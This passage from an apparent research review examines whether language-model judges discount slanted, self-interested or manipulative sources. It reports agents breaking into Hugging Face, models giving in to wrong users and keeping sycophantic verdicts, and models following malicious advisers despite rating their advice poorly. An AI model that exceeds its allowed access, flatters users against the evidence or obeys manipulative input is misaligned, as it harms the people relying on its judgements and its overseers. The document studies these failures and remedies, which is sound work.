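Both systems were right in 88–90% of cases when the statement asserted the risk. When it denied the risk, *LITMUS* was right in 89% and GPT-OSS-120B in 83%. The paper gives 94% for *LITMUS*, which doesn't match its own counts. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly found a risk in 55 of the 120 cases without one, compared with 11 for *LITMUS*. But *LITMUS* missed 23 of the 200 real risks, which may be the worse mistake in a safety review, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none.

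Tirupathi and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that their system, *LITMUS*, isn't sensitive to how the claim is worded. *LITMUS* found a risk in 229 cases when the claim asserted one and in 188 when the claim denied it. GPT-OSS-120B's count rose from 231 to 255. *LITMUS* was more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B when the claim denied a risk, but a developer's denial might still make it less likely to find one.

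Published evidence can also be slanted. One case was based on Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. *LITMUS* found research describing very accurate house-price models and concluded that poor performance wasn't a risk. Researchers have reasons to publish their successes, so using the literature instead of a developer's account can replace one optimistic source with another.

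### Comparing accounts of the same failure

Researchers can use incidents to test judges on real safety documents, because later or outside accounts can reveal what the developer left out. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that many conversations in which contractors gave feedback on its models had run without its usual biological weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report raised the February rating from very low to low and acknowledged that the original had not considered the platforms the contractors used as a source of risk.

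Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But The Next Web put the number of conversations in its headline and gave more weight to Anthropic's statement that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The February report didn't mention contractors, so a judge reading it had no claim about them to discount. At best, the judge could have noticed that the report didn't cover every place where people used the models, and allowed for kinds of failure it couldn't specify.

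An experimenter could take a model whose training data ends before August, give it the February report, and ask how likely the company was to revise its rating upwards within six months. The experiment would need many reports, including some that later events supported, because otherwise a judge that distrusted every developer would score well. Even the August report is not an independent standard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report left hacking out of its core threats and that the trust entitled to request an outside review had not done so.

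Outside reviews make better comparisons. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research, the second of which anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. Researchers could give a judge a developer's report with and without the outside review, or before and after the changes that followed the review.

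OpenAI and METR have both described the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An experimenter could test a judge model by giving it only the facts that both accounts include, once in OpenAI's wording and once in METR's, and asking it each time to estimate the chance of a similar incident within a year. Any difference between the two estimates would come from the wording. The experimenter could then add the facts and causes that appear in only one account, to measure how much each account's choice of what to include changes the estimate.

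The combined record would be the best available standard, but it might be incomplete. An outside investigator may see only what the developer provides, and may have reasons to stress a failure or to stay on good terms with the developer. The experimenter would therefore need incidents from several developers and investigators before blaming a judge's error on the developer's account.

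## Do models discount a source that has something to gain?

A careful reader trusts a claim less when the person making it gains from being believed. In 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues ran three increasingly realistic experiments to test whether language models do the same. They compared the models with the rational model of vigilance, which uses a speaker's benevolence and incentives to predict how far to trust their recommendation.

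### Advice and a secret look

In the first experiment, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. The first player had easier pictures with the same answers. After guessing, the second player either received a number the first player had chosen to send as advice or secretly saw the first player's real guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against itself.

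Both models moved their guesses less towards the advice than towards a guess they had secretly seen, as people do. They also moved further when players shared the reward than when players competed for it. But this was easy because the models were told in the prompt that advice didn't have to be honest and that spying always revealed the true guess, whereas a founder's pitch comes with no such warning.

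When the models reasoned step by step before updating, they trusted both kinds of number more. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved about a third of the way. Some of this may be reasonable, though Wu and colleagues see it as a failure of vigilance. The models' first guesses were right only 16–43% of the time, compared with 55% for people, so using the number from a player with easier pictures could improve their answers more.

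### Friends, strangers and commissions

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave language models the recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines that earlier studies had given to people. The models rated each offer for 16 combinations of adviser and payment. In separate conversations, they also rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the adviser. The researchers used these ratings to calculate the rational model's predictions, then compared them with the language models' ratings of the offers.

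| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The four leading non-reasoning models did well, while the three reasoning models (the last three rows) did worse. DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself with one of −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received a recommendation. The second role is closer to what an LLM judge does.

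Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because asking the non-reasoning models to think step by step barely changed their correlations. Wu and colleagues also ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for most of the others, which makes their averages noisier. They limited all step-by-step answers to 750 tokens (roughly 550 words), which could have cut a reasoning model's answers short.

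As in the human studies, each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, so it could hardly overlook the payment.

### 300 YouTube adverts

The third experiment used 300 YouTube sponsor messages, in which presenters promote a product for money. GPT-4o first replaced the brand names with general descriptions. Then GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

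The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The highest correlation, from GPT-4o, was still only 0.31.

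Longer adverts seemed to lower the correlation. With the added sentence, one version of the GPT-4o test had a correlation of 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the adverts and zero for the longest. But six of the 24 correlations are zero to 14 decimal places, which real ratings would almost never produce. In those cases, the rational model may have predicted the same quality for every advert.

These correlations measure whether a model's product ratings are consistent with its own ratings of trust and incentives, not whether the product ratings are accurate. Nobody established how good the products were. A model could rate every product 20 points too high without changing its correlation. It could also trust the wrong channels and have the same correlation, as long as its product ratings reflected that misplaced trust.

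A low correlation doesn't prove that a model was gullible, either. The rational model uses only the speaker's benevolence and incentives, but a real advert also describes the product, and a careful judge should consider that description. Every presenter was also a stranger with a sponsor, so trust and incentives probably varied much less than in the vignettes, where the adviser could be a stranger with a $1,000 bonus or a romantic partner with none. Even a perfect judge's correlation would probably have fallen. The effect of the added sentence is better evidence that the models had neglected motives, because the adverts were the same with and without it.

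### A sales representative's word

A newer paper, *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026), tests judges on claims they can't check. Seven models read transcripts of 100 sales calls and decided whether each customer was worth pursuing. A deal could fail because the order cost more than the customer's budget or because installation would take too long. The seller's representative often said that there was no such problem, but only the company's price list and installation policy could show whether this was true.

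In 31 cases, the representative's assurance was false. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, accepted 87–97% of these assurances when given only the transcript. Balakavi concludes that the models were persuaded, but notes that he did not confirm this by removing the assurance and checking whether the verdict changed.

His counts suggest a different explanation. The representative said the timeline was fine in all 100 calls, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a careful judge should ignore it. But the timeline was fine in 88 of them, so a judge that knew this base rate and ignored the representative would also have approved it every time. The representative said the budget was fine in 76 calls, and this was true in 57 of them, or 75%. In the other 24 calls, the budget was fine in 20, or 83%. The assurance was therefore no evidence that the budget was fine, but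 approving the budget was still the best guess.

If we look only at the 31 false assurances, any judge that follows the base rate seems gullible. A probability would have been more informative than a yes or no, because a careful judge might put the chance that the budget was fine at about 77% and a gullible one at 95%.

When Balakavi also gave GPT-4o the price list and policy, it found more of the real problems but reported many that didn't exist, so the share of calls it got exactly right fell from 53% to 20%. Newer models did much better at a similar task, in which they first extracted the facts and then judged the deal with the price list available. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76% exactly right, close to the 80% that a simple program got from the same extracted facts.

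### Good and bad advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models can tell good advice from bad while carrying out a task. The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the 24 tasks had a right answer. In four, the model had to follow links between websites to find a pirated video game without downloading a virus. In ten, it had to choose the best of several online listings, one of which was a scam. In the other ten, it had to choose which proposed code change would fix a security flaw.

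Another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. The researchers gave it the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead the model doing the task. They told that model only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

Without an adviser, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to 31%. In the shopping tasks, malicious advice reduced success to 22%, about the same as choosing at random. Models that did well alone weren't significantly more likely to do well with a malicious adviser.

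These averages rest on very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the website tasks, but there were only four. The advisers were also more extreme than most advocates, because they knew the right answer and steered others away from it. A founder usually praises the company whether it is good or bad.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the value of the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice, and every model rated helpful advice significantly higher. The models could therefore distinguish helpful from malicious advice on average, but often followed the malicious advice anyway.

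### A harness that weighs the adviser

To use these ratings, Robinson and colleagues built a program they call a vigilance harness, which queries the model three times in separate conversations. In one, the model reads the advice and extracts the recommended action. In another, it rates that action's value, *v*, without seeing how the adviser argued for it. In the last, it chooses an action without seeing any advice.

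The harness keeps a running estimate, λ, of how far the adviser can be trusted. It takes the likelihood of the rating to be (1 + *v*)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − *v*)/2 if the adviser is malicious, applies Bayes' rule, and moves λ only part of the way to the result. When the advice differs from the model's own choice, the harness follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

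In a task with a single choice, λ starts at 0.5. With the researchers' settings, a positive rating *v* raises λ to 0.5 + *v*²/4. If the model succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the harness overrides its choice only when *v* is above about 0.89. Helpful advice in the shopping tasks had an average rating of only 0.65, so the harness must have ignored much of it.

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with simply warning the model that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the advice only if it seemed correct. The last column of the table averages the results for helpful and malicious advisers, assuming that half of all advisers are malicious.

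| Method | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no safeguard | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Advice with a warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Advice through the harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| No adviser | – | – | 71% |

The harness protected the models from malicious advice twice as well as the warning did, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. If half the advisers were malicious, the models would have done just as well ignoring all advice. If fewer than about a third were malicious, following advice with no safeguard would work better than either using the harness or working alone.

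A less cautious version worked better on some tasks. As a check, Robinson and colleagues also set τ to 0.5, so that in a single-choice task the harness follows any advice with a positive rating. With an even mix of advisers on the shopping and coding tasks, this version would succeed 77% of the time, versus 67% for the models alone and 63% for unfiltered advice. On the website tasks it did far worse than the models alone, probably because the models rated even the right links barely above zero, since a pirate download site looks dangerous even when it is the right choice.

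The harness depends on the quality of these ratings. In ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game where a player pushes boxes onto targets, the models rated bad moves too favourably, and the warning worked better than the harness.

### Second-hand facts and named sources

A model can also discount a claim because it is secondhand. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured this using short scenes with a statement about each. For example, a model might estimate the chance that it has rained from wet ground and open umbrellas, then read that a water festival is taking place nearby. Jhang introduced the new fact either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

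Under the plain wording, the new facts moved the models' estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Hearsay moved them less in all but one of the 15 model set-ups. In 13 of these, the difference was statistically significant and ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to about 20. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash more time to reason didn't change the size of its discount.

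Hearsay also made the estimates move in the wrong direction more often in the seven set-ups for which Jhang reports this. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of updates in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. This part of the change wasn't discounting, because a careful reader who doubts a report should move less but has no reason to move the other way.

Nobody knows the right discount for these scenes, and Jhang doesn't claim to. The anonymous "someone" also has no apparent motive, so the experiment shows only that models treat reported facts as weaker than established ones. A founder's claims should usually get a larger discount than a bystander's hearsay, but this experiment can't show whether models apply one.

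Naming a source can affect a verdict for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten source conditions, including one with no source given.

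When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at about 6% across all topics and 24% on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the source was changed to an American.

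The models' explanations suggest that they judged whether the statement was what a person from that country would be expected to think, rather than judging the statement itself. Germani and Spitale propose that models assume people share their government's position, and suggest that training to be politically careful might contribute. They didn't test either idea.

A judge that was alert to motives would, if anything, give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. Someone in China who supports Taiwan's independence takes a risk by saying so, which makes the statement more likely to be sincere. Similarly, an investor should give more weight to a founder who volunteers that a quarter of the clinics have cancelled. A judge that discounted this admission because founders don't normally say such things would be adjusting for the source in the wrong direction.

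### Users who are right and users who are wrong

A vigilant model should accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both. After a model answered an exam question, a simulated user pushed it towards the right answer if it had been wrong, or a wrong answer if it had been right. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook.

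This is sycophancy rather than absorption, but it shows how models treat claims they can't verify. As in the study of plausible explanations for image questions, the researchers calculated d′, which here measures how well a model distinguishes valid corrections from invalid ones.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Their d′, which measures how well a model separates valid corrections from wrong ones, was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models gave in 53–81% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 55–97%, and Llama 3.3 70B almost always. These five models also accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, but mostly because they accepted nearly any correction. Their d′ was below 0.9, except for Llama's, which couldn't be measured because its acceptance rates were too close to 100%.

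Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The models couldn't look up the books, and the researchers had invented the ones cited in support of wrong answers. More forceful wording had little effect, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give in. A founder who cites a market report that the judge can't open may therefore gain more than one who writes more insistently.

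Basta and colleagues also instructed three models to change an answer only if the new one survived re-examination or the user offered evidence the model could check. Llama then accepted the answers of 11% of wrong experts, down from 97%, but also accepted those of only 38% of right experts, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answers less often with both kinds of user and got no better at telling them apart. The instruction barely affected the small Ministral model.

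In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models, including Llama, which had given in readily on exam questions, never broke this rule in 960 conversations without valid verification. The rule gave the models something definite to check, which a model reading a pitch for an investor usually lacks.

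### Why recognise a slant and still follow it?

The models that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed bad advice even though they gave it low ratings. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect spin in trial abstracts, but the spin still raised the ratings it gave. People can make the same mistake. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports that in some experiments on cheap talk, receivers trusted messages too much even when they knew the sender's incentives, while in others they were too cautious.

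One possible cause is training on human approval, which may reward models for going along with what they are told. Robinson and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after such training. Models differed widely in the study by Basta and colleagues, which suggests that any such effect isn't inevitable. A tendency to please the user is probably not the main cause, because whether the user would see the answer made little difference to the answers of the models that Shapira and colleagues tested. The main cause could still be a more general tendency to trust whatever is in the prompt.

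Long documents might also distract a model from the source's motives. The YouTube experiment is some evidence for this, since the models did worse on longer adverts and better when a sentence reminded them of the incentives. But longer adverts also contain more information about the product, which gives a careful judge more reason to depart from the rational model. A fairer test would lengthen the same adverts with irrelevant text. Distraction can't easily explain the results with malicious advisers, because Robinson and colleagues presented the advice at every step and labelled it as an outside suggestion.

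A third possibility is that evaluating a claim and suspecting its source are separate steps, and that models often skip the second unless the prompt asks for it. The vigilance harness comes closest to testing this. Its success against malicious advisers is weak evidence, because ignoring all advice would have worked slightly better. The results with τ at 0.5 are stronger evidence, because the models' own ratings were good enough to improve their choices on the shopping and coding tasks, so the models had useful judgements that they weren't acting on.

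Even so, the harness changes several things at once, because it also hides the adviser's arguments and makes the model choose an action independently. The experiment on trial abstracts has a similar problem, because the prompt that made models look for spin first also included an instruction to be sceptical. A cleaner experiment would have the model rate the advice and then act in the same conversation, with the advice still visible and no warning.

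Finally, a judge may know that a claim is slanted without knowing what to believe instead. If a founder says that the market is worth $2 billion, the judge may suspect exaggeration but still not know whether the true figure is $1.5 billion or $200 million. This would explain why the warning from Robinson and colleagues and the instruction from Basta and colleagues mostly reduced models' trust in good and bad sources alike. No experiment has isolated this cause, but a study could give a judge the same pitch with or without a warning about the founder's motives, and with or without independent figures for the market. If the judge mainly lacks information, the figures should improve its estimates much more than the warning does.

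## Does hiding the advocate's framing help?

Warning a model about its source mostly made it rely less on both good and bad advice. Prompts that tell a model to look for spin, consider a presenter's incentives or correct for optimism also leave the slanted text in its context, so it has to estimate how it would have judged without that text. The alternative is to remove the slant before the judge reads the text.

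### Asking a model to forget

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the two approaches on decisions where a person's race and gender should not matter. It used 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, in which "yes" was always the better answer for the person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races produced 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts omitted race and gender and called the person "they".

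A language model can start each conversation with no memory of the last one. Its answer to the blind version therefore shows what it would have decided without the information, which nobody can find out about a human judge.

The models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers measured answers in *logits*, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from the blind ones.

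| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version above | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers, and asking for the blind answer moved them furthest. If Qwen's blind answer were 50%, a shift of 1.34 logits towards "yes" would raise it to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 logits would raise it to 99.6%.

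For the last row, the researchers put a correctly redacted scenario into the conversation as though the model had written it, then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. The model still answered differently from its blind copy.

These distances somewhat exaggerate the practical harm, because going from 99% to 99.99% is a shift of 4.6 logits but doesn't change the decision. The blind prompts also seem to have lacked the extra instructions, so the wording of those instructions alone may have changed the answers. Still, some answers did reverse. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default but clearly disfavoured them when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

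The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups. After redaction within the conversation, Christian and Mazor found no significant effect of race or gender. But GPT-4.1 was then more likely to answer "yes" than its blind copy, and Qwen was less likely to. Comparing matched pairs would miss this error because it affects both versions alike. Similarly, an investor who tells a model to ignore a founder's enthusiasm might get the same estimate for an enthusiastic pitch and a plain one, and both estimates could be wrong.

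Researchers who test a model's financial forecasts on old documents have a similar problem, because the model's training data may include what happened next. According to *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025), earlier work found that telling a model to use only information from before a certain date did not fully remove this advantage. The paper instead replaces the names in the text so that the model can't connect it with events in its training data.

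### Asking a copy that never knew

A fresh copy of a model that receives a correctly redacted prompt cannot see the information that was removed. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy and reading its answer. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. Both models almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

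The models' own redactions were often faulty. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

The researchers therefore gave the models the answers to correctly redacted prompts. Both models mostly accepted these answers, and their final decisions were closer to the blind decisions than with no instruction and showed no significant racial or gender bias.

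They then tried the same method on sycophancy, using 60 disputes between two people, such as flatmates who disagree about washing up. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Qwen's support for a position was 16.1 logits higher when it was labeled as the user's, and GPT-4.1's was 9.3 logits higher. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other person by 5.9 logits.

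The blind copies saw labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" instead. Qwen followed its copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user (94% versus 89% for Qwen, and 83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1). At least one of Qwen's figures must be wrong, because its overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups of cases, but the direction is the same for both models.

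Christian and Mazor interpret these overrides as knowing sycophancy, because the models had the unbiased answer and rejected it. But the models gave one-word answers, so their reasons are unknown, and the original bias may simply have persisted. Either way, an investor can avoid the problem by using the blind copy's answer as the verdict, without passing it back to a model that has read the pitch.

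In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) also found that a separate reader works better. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opinions such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta", and tested whether turning them into questions made the replies less sycophantic. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 with an instruction in the prompt not to be sycophantic, 0.16 when the model rewrote the opinion as a question and answered it in the same conversation, and −0.55 when one model rewrote it and another answered.

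Some of this improvement is automatic, because the second model had no opinion left to agree with. The topics had no clear right answers, so the study shows that the replies became less flattering but not whether they became more accurate.

### Warnings that seem to work

Warnings worked better in a more recent study. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question. Only the wrong answer had citations, and they were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time without a warning and 90.6% when the prompt described the bias toward answers with citations. The accuracy of Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, rose from 51.0% to 74.8%.

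Having the judge review its first verdict for bias helped less here, raising Opus's accuracy to 84.4%. The reviewing model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

However, the invented citations always supported the wrong answer, so a judge could improve its score by marking down every answer with a citation. Similarly, a model warned about spin could take a few points off every abstract labelled as spun. Adding pairs in which the right answer has the citations would show whether the judges had become more discerning.

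The two studies also set different tasks. In one, a warning about fake citations shows the judge which direction to correct in, and a capable model can often answer correctly anyway. In the other, a model has to estimate how far the information has moved its answer in order to reproduce its blind answer. An investor's model faces a task closer to the second, because it may be able to determine that it should lower its estimate for a pitch but not by how much.

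### Considering the opposite wording

Another approach leaves the slant in place but makes the model consider its opposite. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added remarks such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A" to questions without settled answers, and measured how much six models' answers followed the remark. Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable, as it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 towards disagreeing with the user.

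Asking the models to reason about what they would answer under the opposite remark, and with no remark, worked much better. Claude Opus 4.6 had been about 25 times as likely to say "yes" to debate questions when a confident remark favoured "yes" as when it favoured "no", but with this reasoning the two rates were nearly equal. Haiku overcorrected further, and the small model Gemma 3 4B still followed confident remarks. In the other conditions the models had to answer in a single word, so the chance to reason at all may explain part of the improvement. In a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence.

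Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, applied a similar idea to social stereotypes. They define *framing disparity* as the difference between a model's measured bias on positively and negatively worded questions. Their method has three stages:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the opposite wording.
2. It compares the two wordings and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
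3. It revises its first answer using the guideline.

Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on a test called BBQ. Other debiasing prompts often lowered average bias but left a gap between the wordings.

The BBQ result is less impressive than it looks because Lim and colleagues used only questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. The right choice was always "Unknown", so a model that said "Unknown" more often would improve on both measures without understanding the wording any better. Similarly, a judge that gave every pitch 20% would absorb no optimism.

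Only part of the gain also comes from considering the opposite wording. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, the full method reduced the gap between wordings from 12.3 points to 0.2, but simply asking the model to revise its answer reduced it to 2.1. On questions about gender, the gap fell only from 3.9 to 2.5.

For a pitch, this method could reword "three in four of our clinics have stayed" as "one in four has cancelled" and ask the judge for a verdict consistent with both wordings. If the founder doesn't say how many clinics stayed or cancelled, there is no claim to reword.

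### A procedure for a pitch

Researchers have tried filtering a prompt before a model answers it since at least 2023. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model rewrites its context without the parts likely to mislead it, then answers from the rewrite alone. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) tests a similar method called Self-Help, in which a model rewrites a biased prompt and the new version is used in a new session. A pitch usually contains several biases, and *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) argues that direct rewriting works poorly on such prompts. Its method checks each sentence separately.

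A pitch is much harder to redact than the prompts Christian and Mazor used. Removing race, gender or the label "my side" only means deleting a few words, and the models still left pronouns in. A founder's slant affects the choice of facts, their order and the adjectives, often in the same sentences as the evidence. Christian and Mazor could also treat the blind answer as correct by definition, but a blind verdict on a pitch may still be too optimistic.

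Suppose the dental founder writes: "An incredible 40 clinics have already chosen us, and monthly revenue tripled last year as dentists fell in love with the product. Clinics save up to six hours a week. We will be the default scheduling system for dentistry." As before, 10 of the 40 clinics have cancelled and revenue has been flat for five months. The investor could have one model prepare the facts and another judge them.

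| Step | What is left | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Extract checkable facts | An incredible 40 clinics have already chosen us; monthly revenue tripled last year; clinics save up to six hours a week | The prediction about dentistry and the claim that dentists love the product |
| Restate them neutrally | 40 clinics have signed up; monthly revenue tripled last year; clinics save at most six hours a week | "Incredible", "already" and the favourable reading of "up to" |
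| Drop the author and valence | The same facts in a fixed order under plain headings, with no names | The founder's voice, and the order and emphasis that favour good news |
| Judge in a fresh conversation | The list and a neutral question about profitability | The judge's access to the original pitch |

The third step should also standardise the layout. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers.

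After all four steps, every fact on the list is still favourable. The 10 cancellations and the five flat months are missing from the judge's input, and rewording can't recover them.

Hiding the advocate's framing can even make omissions harder to notice. A reader who knows that a founder wrote the pitch can take missing recent revenue figures as a sign of bad news. A judge given an anonymous list of facts may treat it as a neutral summary and infer nothing from the missing figures.

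The investor can preserve this clue by writing a checklist before seeing any pitch. The extracting model then fills in each item or writes "not stated", so the list includes "cancellations: not stated" and "revenue in the last five months: not stated". The list should also include a note that the company supplied the facts and whether anyone has checked them. This hides the founder's name and tone from the judge but still shows that the source had something to gain.

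*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that removing names and figures from financial texts can also remove context a reader needs to interpret the rest. For example, a monthly loss of $50,000 is more serious for a new company with $100,000 in the bank than for one with $5 million. The investor should therefore hide the company's name but keep its age, size and sector.

### When the extractor passes on the slant

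The model that prepares the list reads the founder's prose, so it could absorb the optimism and pass it on in a neutral tone. It might turn "40 clinics have chosen us" into "the company has 40 customers", which is false because only 30 remain. The judge would have no way to notice the error, and the plain wording would make it look like an established fact.

Extraction can change a verdict even when every extracted fact is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models shorten 300 sections of quarterly company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook was good, neutral or bad. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries, the verdict differed from the full-text verdict 31.5% of the time, whereas rereading the full text changed the verdict only 7.0% of the time.

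The summaries tended to keep headline results and lose the caveats and comparisons that qualified them. These qualifying facts made up 25% of all facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing qualifying facts back to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added other missing facts.

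Lee and colleagues count any change from the verdict on the original text as a loss, though some changes may have been corrections. Managers write these sections about their own companies, so the full text is itself advocate-written, and some summaries may have removed a slant that had misled the judge. But whether the judges became more or less favourable depended on which model wrote the summary, so much of the change probably came from the summarising models.

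Asking the summariser to keep each fact's necessary comparisons and caveats reduced the share of changed verdicts to 21.2%. The share fell to 19.5% when an agent checked several summaries against the source and chose the best one. In early tests, the agent did worse when it could also edit the summaries. A two-page pitch needs much less shortening than a filing, so an investor can just tell the extractor to keep every qualification.

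Shortening a text does not always add slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of news articles usually had less political bias and negative emotion than the originals. When a summary was more frightening than its article, it was usually because the model had condensed a claim or weakened its hedges. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in about 15% of summaries, and one small model in 34.5%. The models tended to play down praise in the reviews, so an extractor could also make a good company look worse than it is.

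The extractor should not be told what the founder wants from the reader, because a goal can slant how a model words true facts. An instruction to "summarise this company's case for investment" in effect gives the extractor the founder's goal. In experiments by Giannouris and colleagues, the wording was more slanted with extra reasoning than without it in all four models they tested both ways, although for some the increase was small.

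No one appears to have tested the full procedure on founders' pitches, but an investor can test the extractor without waiting to see which companies succeed. The investor writes two versions of a pitch with the same facts, one promotional and one plain, and has the extractor process each in a separate conversation. The two lists should match, apart from small variations that also appear when the extractor processes the same version twice. If "40 sign-ups" becomes "40 customers" only in the list from the promotional version, the extractor has absorbed the founder's optimism.

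Matching lists would still both lack the cancellations. To learn about those, the investor has to ask the founder or find another source.

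## Does hearing the other side help?

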